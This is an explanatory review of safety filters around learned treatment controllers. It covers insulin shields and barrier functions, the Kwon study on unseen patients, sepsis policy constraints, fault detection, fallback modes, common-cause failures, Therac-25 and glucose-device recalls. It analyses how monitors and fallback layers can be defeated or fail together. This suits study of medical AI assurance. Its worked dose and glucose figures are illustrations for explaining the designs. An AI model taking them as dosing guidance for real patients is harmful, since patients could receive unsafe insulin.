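Suppose a patient has a glucose of 180 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and 1 unit of insulin on board above the basal amount. Without food or further insulin, glucose should settle at 130 mg/dL. The learned controller orders another 1.5 units, which would bring glucose down to 55 mg/dL.

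**The Simplex architecture** combines a new controller, a simple controller that engineers already trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. Software engineers devised it in the 1990s so that they could run new control software on a working system without having to trust that software. For each command, the monitor predicts the state the patient would be in afterwards and checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the patient safe from there. If so, the command goes through; otherwise, the trusted controller takes over until the patient is well inside the safe region.

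In the example, the trusted controller might be the patient's pre-programmed basal rate. It cannot reverse an overdose, so the monitor has to reject the 1.5 units before the pump delivers them. The patient then receives only basal insulin and settles at 130. Simplex is attractive because engineers need proofs only about the monitor and the trusted controller, which are small programs compared with a neural network. Its drawback is that the patient loses the benefit of the learned controller whenever the monitor switches controllers, even if a slightly smaller dose would have been safe.

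**A control barrier function** lets the filter make a smaller correction. It is a function h of the patient's state that is positive when the patient is safe and reaches zero at the boundary. In the example, with 70 mg/dL as the boundary:

h = glucose − 50 × insulin on board − 70 = 180 − 50 − 70 = 60

The filter requires that no command use up more than a set share of h in one step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − c) × h(now)

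The filter picks the command closest to the controller's order among those that meet this condition, a step called projection. With c = 0.2, h must stay at or above 48. Each unit lowers h by 50, so the filter cuts the order from 1.5 units to 0.24, the largest permitted dose. At the next reading it would allow 0.19 units, then 0.15, and the total would approach 1.2 units without exceeding it. The filter would leave an order of 0.1 units unchanged.

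Sometimes no safe command exists. If the patient had 3 units of insulin on board instead of 1, glucose would be heading for 30 mg/dL, and even a dose of zero would leave h negative. An insulin filter can then only stop delivery and signal that the patient needs carbohydrate.

**Shielding** by masking actions suits a policy that chooses from a fixed list. Suppose the list contains insulin doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units. The shield forecasts the lowest glucose after each dose, here 130, 105, 80 and 55 mg/dL, and removes any dose whose forecast falls below a threshold, say 80. The policy then chooses from the other three. The forecast can come from equations or another neural network. A learned forecast may be more accurate, but it makes the filter as hard to analyse as the controller.

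Each of these designs needs a model of the patient, and the protection is only as good as that model. If a unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of the modeled 50, the 2.2 units that the barrier function eventually allows, including the unit already on board, would bring glucose to 48 mg/dL. A false sensor reading would cause a switch, a projection or a mask to act on the wrong glucose value.

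Insulin researchers have used a filter close to projection, though not around a learned controller. The safety layer by Villa-Tamayo and colleagues multiplies each dose from a model predictive controller by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to keep insulin on board within its limit. The layer can therefore leave a dose unchanged, reduce it or cancel it, but cannot increase it.

*An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned component placed inside an existing safety layer. A detector checks the sensor data for signs of a meal, and a neural network then selects the meal dose without information on how much the patient has eaten. The system has 24 networks for each patient, one for each combination of three meals and eight pre-meal glucose ranges. Each network can select only from the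 doses listed for its range, so the list is itself a hard limit. The existing layer, SAFE, surrounds the whole system and raises the glucose target when insulin on board approaches its maximum.

In 68 virtual adults, this arrangement kept glucose in range 71.2% of the time, with 0.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL. A hybrid system with a standard dose calculator and imperfect carbohydrate counts did better, with 76.2% in range and 0.1% below 70 mg/dL, but the learned calculator spared patients from announcing meals. Ahmad and colleagues did not report how much of the safety came from the outer layer, at least in their main comparison.

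### Eight policies and the patients they had not seen

Kwon and two colleagues measured how well safety learned in training carries over to new patients, and how much of the lost safety a shield can restore. They presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. One of the three researchers works at Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors.

The software gave advice rather than controlling a pump. Every five minutes, it could recommend a bolus (a single dose of insulin) or a meal, while basal insulin stayed fixed. The results therefore apply to closed-loop devices only by analogy. However, the simulated patients in the main experiments followed every accepted recommendation, so the software acted much like a controller of meal and correction doses.

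The simulator covered type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one. Each of these three categories included children, adolescents and adults, which made nine groups of ten patients. For each group, the team trained policies with eight constrained algorithms on a single patient for 5 million steps. They then tested the policies on the other nine patients over seven simulated days, without retraining.

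The simulator had its own hard limits, which applied with or without a shield. It blocked any bolus when the sensor read below 70 mg/dL, required an hour between boluses and allowed no more than eight a day.

The comparison below uses time in range and a risk index that rises as glucose moves away from normal in either direction. The index is 7.7 at a constant 70 or 180 mg/dL and about 22 at a constant 50 mg/dL.

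| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
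| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Examples of safe performance were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both thresholds on the training patient, but none of those seven met either on the unseen patients. Time in range fell by 10 percentage points for PPO-Lag, which uses the Lagrangian method. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, failed even on its training patient.

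Training on one patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data from individual patients are scarce. A manufacturer could train on a large and varied set of virtual patients and would probably see a smaller drop, but the guarantee would still be an average over the patients in the simulator.

### How the predictive shield works

The shield checks the policy's recommendations at each step, using a neural network that forecasts glucose for the next two hours. The network combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighting each one using the patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

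1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favours a rescue meal of about 15 g of carbohydrate and discourages all insulin. This rule does not use the forecast.
2. If glucose is 80 mg/dL or higher, the shield takes the boluses that the policy rates highest and pairs each with every possible meal size.
3. It forecasts glucose for each pair. If the lowest value falls under 80 mg/dL, or the highest goes over an upper threshold, the shield lowers the probability of that action.
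4. If it finds no danger, it leaves the policy's choice alone.

The shield helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14.15 percentage points to 93% with PPO-Lag and by 13.5 points with CPO. For type 1 diabetes, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, which matches the mean for the six algorithms that improved; the mean for all eight was 4.5. Without a pump, time in range rose by 4.5 points with PPO-Lag, but glucose varied more, probably because rescue meals cause abrupt rises.

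This kind of filter can only choose among the options it receives. PCPO's policies were poor without the shield, and in type 1 diabetes their time in range stayed at about 35% with it.

The team also tested what happens when patients ignore some of the advice. With PPO-Lag and the shield, time in range across all diabetes types was 84.4% when patients accepted every recommendation, 81.9% when they accepted three in four and 80.7% when they accepted half.

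### Why the rule-based shield often made control worse

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a shield with fixed rules, modelled on features of commercial pumps. It forced a rescue meal and blocked insulin when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. It blocked boluses when glucose was below 100 mg/dL and falling. It forced a correction bolus when glucose was above 250 mg/dL, unless at least 2 units of insulin were already on board.

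The detailed results for PPO-Lag come from an appendix whose averages differ slightly from the main results. For example, the gain in type 2 diabetes is 13.6 points in the appendix and 14.15 in the main results.

| Diabetes type and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| Type 1, rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
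| Type 1, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |
| Type 2 with pump, none | 80.1% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 4.9 |
| Type 2 with pump, rule-based | 72.6% | 3.7% | 10.4% | 8.2 |
| Type 2 with pump, predictive | 93.6% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 2.5 |

Kwon and colleagues attribute the fixed rules' poor results to a feedback loop. A forced correction for high glucose overshoots and causes low glucose, which triggers a rescue meal that raises glucose again. Blocking insulin based on the current reading also leaves patients with too little insulin later.

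But in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield under all eight algorithms. With CPO, for example, these events fell from 12.4% to 1.8% under the fixed rules and to 5.5% under the predictive shield. Severe hypoglycaemia can kill within hours, while moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years, so a designer might reasonably accept less time in range to get fewer lows.

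The comparison is also less general than it looks. A filter that forces a bolus adds treatment that the controller did not order, whereas pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low only withhold it. A shield restricted to withholding insulin could not have started the cycle with a forced correction. The 2-unit threshold was also the same for all the simulated patients, who weighed between 24 and 111 kg, although two units are a large dose for a small child and a modest one for a heavy adult.

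The predictive shield also had a fixed rule. While glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, it discouraged all but the two lowest bolus levels, regardless of the forecast. Some of the shield's advantage may therefore come from this rule, and testing the rule alone would have shown how much.

### The theorem and its conditions

Kwon and colleagues prove that a shield can give a probabilistic guarantee if its forecasts are good enough. They call a forecast (ε, α)-reliable for hypoglycaemia if, for any action, it rarely overestimates glucose by more than ε at any time in the forecast window:

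Pr(max[forecast − true glucose] ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

The theorem concerns a shield that sets its threshold at the failure threshold plus ε. With a reliable forecast, any action that this shield permits satisfies

Pr(lowest true glucose in the window ≥ failure threshold) ≥ 1 − α

If the failure threshold is 70 mg/dL and the margin is 10, the shield permits an action only if the forecast stays at 80 or above. With probability at least 1 − α, true glucose is never more than 10 below the forecast, so it never falls below 70. A similar argument covers high glucose.

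The guarantee applies to one forecast window, but patients wear these devices for years. If α is 1% and a day is divided into twelve independent two-hour windows, the chance of at least one violation in a day could be as high as 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Over a week, it could reach 57%. These figures are upper bounds, not predictions, and real windows overlap and influence one another. Even so, a developer who wanted to guarantee a daily risk of at most 1% this way would need an α of about 0.08%.

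The probability also refers to forecasts in general, not specifically to those for actions the shield permits. Suppose the software forecasts glucose for 1,000 actions and badly overestimates it for ten of them (1%). If the situation is dangerous and the shield permits only 100 actions, all ten bad forecasts could be among them, because overestimated glucose makes an action look safe. Then 10% of the permitted actions would be unsafe. The proof treats the permitted action as if the shield had not used the forecast to select it.

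The guarantee depends on how reliable the forecasts are, and the study does not establish a value for α. The team set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the typical forecast error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main test of the forecasting network. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups, including children with type 1 diabetes, for whom it was 30 mg/dL. These averages count errors in both directions, while only overestimates threaten the guarantee for low glucose, but an average error three times the margin makes a small α very unlikely.

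The network's forecasts also used the time and size of the next scheduled meal, information that a real device would lack. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecast.

### Differences between the theorem and the shield

The theorem assumes that the shield blocks every action that fails the check, but the software the team tested only makes such actions less likely. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the action's score before converting scores to probabilities, which divides the odds of that action by about 150, 22,000 or 3.3 million.

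Suppose the policy gives a 90% probability to an unsafe bolus and 10% to a safe one. A penalty of 5 reduces the probability of the unsafe bolus to about 6%, and a penalty of 15 reduces it to about 3 in a million. Kwon and colleagues tuned the penalty, and so the strength of the safeguard, for each algorithm based on its performance on validation data. An unsafe action can still pass at random without anyone confirming it, so the penalty is neither a hard limit nor a soft one.

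A safety filter that blocks actions completely is easy to program. One rule-based shield did this by giving some actions an infinite penalty, which makes their probability exactly zero. The software then needs at least one action that is always available, such as giving no bolus.

The shield also checks only the boluses that the policy rates highest. If it flags all of them, lower-rated boluses that the shield has not checked become more likely to be chosen.

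The predictive check pauses between 60 and 80 mg/dL. The team found that small amounts of noise in this range made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrates, so they left decisions there to the policy. The simulator still refused boluses below 70 mg/dL. But a forecast would be particularly useful for a patient at 75 mg/dL with falling glucose, and the theorem provides no guarantee in that range.

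For most of the algorithms, the shield intervened in 28–34% of decisions. At that rate, it is a regular part of the control system rather than an emergency backup, so testing the policy without it would not show how the combined system behaves. The shield's forecasts also increased the time needed for simulated evaluations from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds, which may be acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart.

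### Safety constraints on the AI Clinician

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, has been the main test case for learned treatment policies in hospitals. Doctors treat the resulting fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict blood vessels, but they disagree about the right doses. The AI Clinician is a learned policy that recommends doses of both to doctors but does not control a pump.

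*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes software that suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor for intensive-care patients. Its developers used the records of 17,083 patients, divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests one of 25 possible dose combinations.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) explains that the developers limited the AI Clinician's policy from the start to decisions that human clinicians made relatively often. This keeps the policy away from treatments for which the records contain little evidence, but it does not exclude common decisions that are dangerous.

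Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards with the help of clinical experts. Two are forms of undertreatment and two of overtreatment:

| Hazard | Patient's condition | How often clinicians made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% |
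| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high pressure in the central veins | 37.4% |

Clinicians often made three of the four hazardous decisions for patients in the relevant condition, so a rule that permits whatever clinicians often do would allow all three.

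The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. The penalty discouraged these decisions but did not make any action impossible. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the original policy recommended 20,079. The retrained policy recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original policy, but still 1.9% of all decisions.

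A filter that removed the maximum vasopressor dose whenever mean blood pressure exceeded 95 would eliminate that hazard as the study defines it, but the definition does not suit every patient. Festor and colleagues point out that there is no clear threshold for high or low blood pressure, and that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need a higher pressure. A soft limit is therefore better for software that advises, because a doctor can confirm an unusual dose for a good reason. But the doctor is not a complete safeguard, since physicians in the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* failed to stop some unsafe recommendations.

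The two undertreatment hazards need a different kind of filter. Blocking a command cannot help a patient who is receiving too little fluid or vasopressor, so the filter would have to order more itself. It would then have the same problem that the rule-based insulin shield had when it forced corrections.

Other groups have constrained the size of dose changes. Clinicians raise and lower vasopressors gradually, but a policy that considers only the patient's current state may jump from a low dose to a high one. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) reports a method that learns constraints from clinical records. In the paper's own tests, the method reduced both excessive doses and sudden dose changes to zero. This is weaker assurance than a hard limit, because a policy that makes no unsafe recommendations in 1,000 independent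 decisions could still have a true rate of about 0.3%.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) sets minimum values for blood oxygen saturation (92%) and urine output (0.5 mL per kg per hour). It also adds a guard that keeps the policy away from situations where its model of the patient may be unreliable. This addresses the weakness that Kwon and colleagues found, because the model's predictions are least trustworthy for patients unlike those in the data. The guard cannot detect a wrong prediction about a patient who resembles those in the data.

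Checks at each decision can also miss what happens between decisions. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this problem in its tests by following the patient's condition continuously and monitoring lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If decisions are four hours apart, a patient could deteriorate and partly recover before the next check. An insulin system that decides every five minutes has much less of this problem, although the insulin it delivers acts for hours.

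### Evidence from patients

None of the studies described here tested a filter around a learned policy on patients. Kwon and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues used simulators, and Festor and colleagues used hospital records. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combines constraints during training with a filter during use, but it also relies on existing records. A trial from 2025 or 2026 may exist elsewhere, though Zhao's review, which covers the literature through 2025, describes prospective evaluations of reinforcement learning in healthcare as scarce.

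Researchers have tested the SAFE layer and the neural-network insulin controller on patients in separate small trials. Neither trial can show how many of a learned controller's dangerous commands a filter would catch.

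## Fault detection, fallback modes and independent layers

A safety filter works only while the sensor and pump work, so the device also has to detect and respond to faults in both. It needs at least one protection that still works if the sensor or software fails.

### How a device detects faults

Blood-pressure systems use several kinds of sensor, each with its own weaknesses. An arterial line, a thin tube in an artery, gives a reading with every heartbeat. A finger cuff does the same without a needle, but can lose the signal when the patient moves or blood flow to the fingers drops. An arm cuff gives about one reading a minute. In an early system that relied on arm cuffs, monitoring failures, mostly caused by shivering, interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients.

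*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats to sensor data into artifact, drift and delay. An artifact is a brief false reading, such as a spike when a nurse flushes the arterial line. Drift is a bias that builds gradually. Delay means the reading was true when the sensor took it but no longer describes the patient.

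Simple software catches many artifacts. A range check rejects values that no living patient could have, and a slope check rejects changes faster than the body can produce. If blood pressure appears to jump from 72 to 190 mmHg within a second, the slope check discards the reading. The software usually reports a fault only after several bad readings in a row. A separate check detects a frozen signal, since a real measurement always fluctuates a little.

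Drift can pass all of these checks. A glucose sensor that gains 70 mg/dL over six hours changes by only 0.2 mg/dL a minute, much more slowly than glucose rises after a meal. The device or the patient needs a second measurement to notice the error. Under the trial protocol in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, participants test a drop of blood before breakfast and dinner and recalibrate the sensor if its reading differs from the blood value by more than 54 mg/dL. These tests would catch an error of 70 mg/dL, but an error that begins after dinner could go unnoticed until the test before breakfast.

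Pump faults are hard to detect because the pump usually monitors its own motor, not the insulin that reaches the body. The pump can detect a blockage, which raises the pressure in the tubing, but a leak doesn't, so the device has to infer it from the patient's glucose. If glucose keeps climbing despite repeated doses, the insulin may not be reaching the body. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes an algorithm that looks for this pattern. In data from ten infusion sets used in a closed-loop study at a diabetes camp, the algorithm detected both sets that had failed and raised 0.32 false alarms a day (about one every three days). Two failures are far too few to estimate how many it would miss.

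Automatic control can also hide the signs that something is wrong. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a controller holds blood pressure at 70 mmHg. The controller triples the vasopressor dose, so the pressure stays at 70 and the pressure alarm never sounds. The rising dose may be the only visible sign that the patient is getting worse. FDA warns of this effect and recommends that the device display current and past delivery, with alarms where necessary.

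To make communication faults easier to detect, designers can have the controller send a regular "heartbeat" message and have the pump treat its absence as a fault. A watchdog is a timer that the software must keep resetting; if the software freezes, the timer runs out and triggers the fallback. Timestamps identify readings that arrive late. The pump also has to confirm each command, and each command needs its own number so that the pump doesn't deliver a dose twice if its confirmation is lost and the controller resends the command.

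These precautions matter most when the parts come from different companies. Felippe and colleagues found two studies of blood-pressure systems that reported communication failures that delayed or prevented dose changes. The failures were linked to third-party drivers or mismatched protocols.

### Choosing a fallback mode

When a device detects a fault, it can hold the last rate, return to a preset rate or stop delivery. It should sound an alarm in every case, but an alarm does not change the treatment until someone responds.

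Holding the last infusion rate is safer than letting the controller continue with the last measurement. Felippe and colleagues consider using an old measurement acceptable for very short gaps but hazardous for long ones. Suppose the target is 70 mmHg, the last reading was 60, and the accumulated-error term of a PID controller raises the infusion rate by 0.1 mL an hour each minute for every mmHg of error. While the reading stays at 60, the rate climbs by 1 mL an hour each minute, so after 15 minutes it is 15 mL an hour higher, even if the patient's pressure recovered long ago.

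Holding the last rate avoids this growth but continues whatever rate the controller had set when the signal failed. An insulin pump with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour might have been delivering its maximum of 4. Another hour at that rate would add 3 units above basal, enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL in a patient with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit.

Insulin systems therefore tend to return to the preset basal rate, as DBLG2 does. In the six-month trial protocol, the pump does this within 30 minutes of losing the sensor or the phone. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* has the same rule and explains that it limits both under-delivery and over-delivery.

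One way to build such a rule is to give every command an expiry time. If the phone breaks, the last command expires and the pump resumes its own program without a signal from the phone. With a 30-minute expiry, the worst case in the example is 1.5 extra units, or a fall of 75 mg/dL. A shorter expiry would reduce that, but the device would then drop out of automatic mode after every brief loss of signal.

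A patient can tolerate an insulin pump stopping for a while, but a patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if a ventilator stops. The ventilator therefore has to keep delivering breaths even when it no longer receives readings of the patient's oxygen level.

| Device | If delivery stops | If the last rate continues | A reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Tolerable for a short time, dangerous within hours | Low glucose if the last rate was high | Preset basal rate |
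| Ventilator | Brain damage or death within minutes | Too much or too little oxygen if the patient changes | Breaths at preset settings, with an urgent alarm |
| Vasopressor infusion | Blood pressure may collapse within minutes | Pressure may climb if the patient recovers | A recent stable rate for a short time, while staff respond |
| Anaesthetic infusion | The patient may wake during surgery | Anaesthesia may become too deep | Preset rate, with the anaesthetist taking over |
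| Adaptive brain stimulator | Symptoms may return within minutes | Usually tolerable within the clinician's bounds | Constant stimulation |

A single device may need several fallback modes. In the six-month protocol, if the algorithm loses contact with the pump but the pump still receives sensor readings, the pump's own low-glucose feature can suspend insulin, initially at 70 mg/dL or below. If the sensor is missing, the pump returns to the basal rate. If the infusion set is leaking, neither response helps, and the patient has to replace the set.

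A device can also fall back to a more cautious form of automatic control. A blood-pressure system that loses its arterial line could continue with an arm cuff, provided it makes only small dose changes between readings. For cuff-based systems, Felippe and colleagues recommend alerting the clinician when two measurements in a row fail.

The preset rate gives a person time to take over, and FDA asks manufacturers to base that time on how quickly users can realistically react. The agency also recommends telling the user why the mode changed, how much drug the patient received during automatic control, and how to fix the problem.

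Leaving the fallback mode also carries risks. In February 2025, Tandem, an American pump manufacturer, began contacting users about a defect in version 7.9 of its pump software. When the pump lost its connection to the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software miscalculated the glucose trend across the gap. According to the FDA, this could lead to too much or too little insulin. A more cautious design would wait for several new readings before estimating a trend, but this would make the interruption longer.

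### A glucose sensor that reads 70 mg/dL too high

The patient from the earlier example has a reference of 110 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and 0.5 units of insulin on board. Suppose the sensor reads 220 mg/dL when the true value is 150. The insulin-on-board limit then permits 1.7 units above basal, instead of the 0.3 it would permit with a correct reading. If the controller delivers all 1.7 units, they and the 0.5 units already on board will lower glucose by 110 mg/dL, to about 40.

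The checks described above may all miss this error. A reading of 220 is plausible, and if the error built up slowly, each change between readings was plausible too. Comparing the reading with a forecast doesn't help either, because the software predicts a fall of 110 mg/dL and the reading does fall by 110 as long as the error stays constant.

The display therefore shows glucose settling at the reference of 110 mg/dL while the true value approaches 40. An alarm set at 70 would not sound, because a sensor with this error would show 70 only if the patient's glucose were zero. Automatic suspension for low glucose would fail for the same reason.

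A cap on insulin delivery that doesn't depend on the sensor still works when the sensor is faulty. If the pump can deliver at most 1 unit above basal over the next few hours, a total of 1.5 units will act, and glucose will stop falling near 75 mg/dL.

The cap also applies when the sensor is accurate. A patient whose glucose is truly 220 would settle near 145 instead of 110, which is a small drawback compared with the fall to 40 that the cap prevents. But a patient truly at 350 would settle near 275, and would need either to take a dose themselves or to be alerted that the controller had reached its limit.

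The cap has to limit total extra insulin over several hours, because a sensor can also freeze. If the reading stays at 220 mg/dL, the formula always allows 2.2 units on board, and the controller keeps replacing insulin as it wears off. With insulin action set to six hours, the controller delivers about 0.86 extra units an hour, enough to lower glucose by another 43 mg/dL every hour. A limit on insulin on board does not stop this, because the amount on board never rises.

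### Why two layers can fail together

Engineers often describe the reliability of a safeguard by how often it fails on demand, meaning on the occasions when the patient needs it. Suppose two layers each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same occasion once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. A standard way to estimate the result is the beta-factor model, where p is the failure probability of each layer and β is the shared fraction:

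P(both fail) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the shared part is 50 in a million and the independent part is 0.9 in a million. The two layers therefore fail together about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Adding a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps. Three independent layers would all fail together once in a billion demands, but if the shared cause disables all three, the rate stays near 50 in a million. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% lowers the rate to about 11 in a million, even if the individual layers are no more reliable.

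The 5% is only an illustration, and for some faults the fraction is much higher. When a glucose sensor reads 70 mg/dL too high, the insulin-on-board limit, the low-glucose suspension and the low-glucose alarm all act on the same wrong value. For that fault they amount to one layer, even if the manufacturer's risk analysis lists them separately.

Layers can also depend on the same power supply. In 2024, a bug made version 2.7 of Tandem's t:connect phone app crash and restart repeatedly, and the Bluetooth traffic drained the battery of the t:slim X2 pump. When the battery ran out, both the insulin delivery and the pump's alarms stopped. The pump gave low-power warnings before it shut down, but at least 224 people reported complications, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*.

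Designers can reduce the shared fraction by building layers that use different information, power and software. The low-glucose feature in the six-month protocol runs on the pump, so it can work when the phone fails, but it needs the same sensor. A fixed cap in the pump needs neither the phone nor the sensor. A blood test with a separate meter is also independent of the sensor, but it helps only if the patient has a reason to do one.

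### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-known medical case of losing independent safety layers is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reconstructs the failures. The Therac-25 used no machine learning, and it was not a closed-loop device because it did not adjust treatment to the patient's response.

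The Therac-25 could treat patients with a low-current electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The danger was that the strong beam might fire without the target in place. On the earlier Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and independent circuits prevented this. The manufacturer left out some of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the setup.

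In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the magnets and missed the correction, so the machine fired with a dangerous combination of settings. It stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The intense beam had saturated the dose sensors, so the display showed that only 6 of the 202 prescribed units had been delivered. The operator, who was used to frequent minor faults, pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

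The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different software cause. The program checked the position of the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. It added 1 to this variable on every pass through a setup routine. Because the variable could hold only 256 values, it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment.

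The Therac-20 had the same editing error as the Therac-25 in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the error blew fuses but caused no known overdoses, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. On the Therac-25, the same program set up the beam and checked the setup, so a single programming error could defeat both. After the accidents, the manufacturer added independent hardware protection, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

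### Recalls of glucose sensors and insulin pumps

Recall notices show which faults get past the safeguards in current devices, but their injury figures are counts of reports, not failure rates.

Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors have had faults that made readings too high and others that made them too low. In July 2024, the company recalled three lots because a small number of sensors could read too high, as in the example above. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths.

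A much larger recall began in November 2025, when Abbott found that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. It covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. All the deaths occurred outside the United States.

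FDA attributes the danger to wrong treatment decisions over an extended period, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. Some people use these sensors with a connected insulin delivery device, but FDA did not report how many of the injured people did so. A closed-loop controller that received a reading of 65 mg/dL when the true value was 220 would make much the same mistake and withhold insulin, possibly for hours.

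The cap that protects against a falsely high reading does not help here, because it sets only a maximum for insulin delivery. A minimum rate would protect this patient but endanger one whose glucose really was 65. The manufacturer's testing should have caught the defect before sale. After sale, the main independent check was a blood test, which Abbott advised for patients whose readings did not match their symptoms.

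The 2026 recall of the Omnipod 5, a small pod worn on the skin that doses insulin automatically, concerned the pump rather than the sensor. In some pods, torn internal tubing let insulin leak inside the pod. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) lists 49 affected lots and 1,240,115 units.

The pod could not directly detect the leak. If enough insulin reached the electronics to cause a short circuit, the pod sounded an alarm and stopped. Otherwise, the only warning was an alert to check blood glucose, triggered when glucose stayed high and the controller reached its maximum automatic delivery. This limit, designed to prevent overdoses, also served as a late and indirect way to detect leaks, but some leaks triggered neither the alarm nor the alert.

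A leak can also cause the insulin-on-board limit to block insulin the patient needs. Suppose a controller that uses the earlier formula orders 2.2 units for a patient at 220 mg/dL, and half of it leaks. The software still counts 2.2 units on board and temporarily blocks further insulin, but the patient received only 1.1 units and is heading for 165 mg/dL instead of 110.

When Insulet, the manufacturer, announced the recall in March, it had received 18 reports of serious adverse events, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Insulin devices recalled over leak risk, reports of 'serious adverse events'* (2026). By 17 April, it had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. Insulet had added more lots to the recall by then, and the publicity probably prompted more reports. FDA's separate *Insulin Pump Recall* notice for several Omnipod models concerns tears in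 the tubing just above the skin, with 24 serious injuries and no deaths reported by 20 May. Users could sometimes notice that leak from wet skin or the smell of insulin.

Fault detection can cause harm when it stops a pump that could have kept working. Tandem's Mobi pump could wrongly detect a motor fault and stop delivering insulin, and the company had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025, according to MedTech Dive. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* traces a similar shutdown on Tandem's t:slim X2 to faulty wiring in the speaker. HCAM, an association of care homes, reports 59 injuries and no deaths for that fault.

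A pump that cannot sound an alarm is less safe, so it is reasonable for the software to respond to a broken speaker. But the shutdown also stopped the pump from showing real-time glucose readings, just as the patient's glucose was likely to rise. Continuing to deliver insulin at the basal rate and warning the patient by vibration or through the phone would probably have been a safer fallback.

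## Human override and takeover

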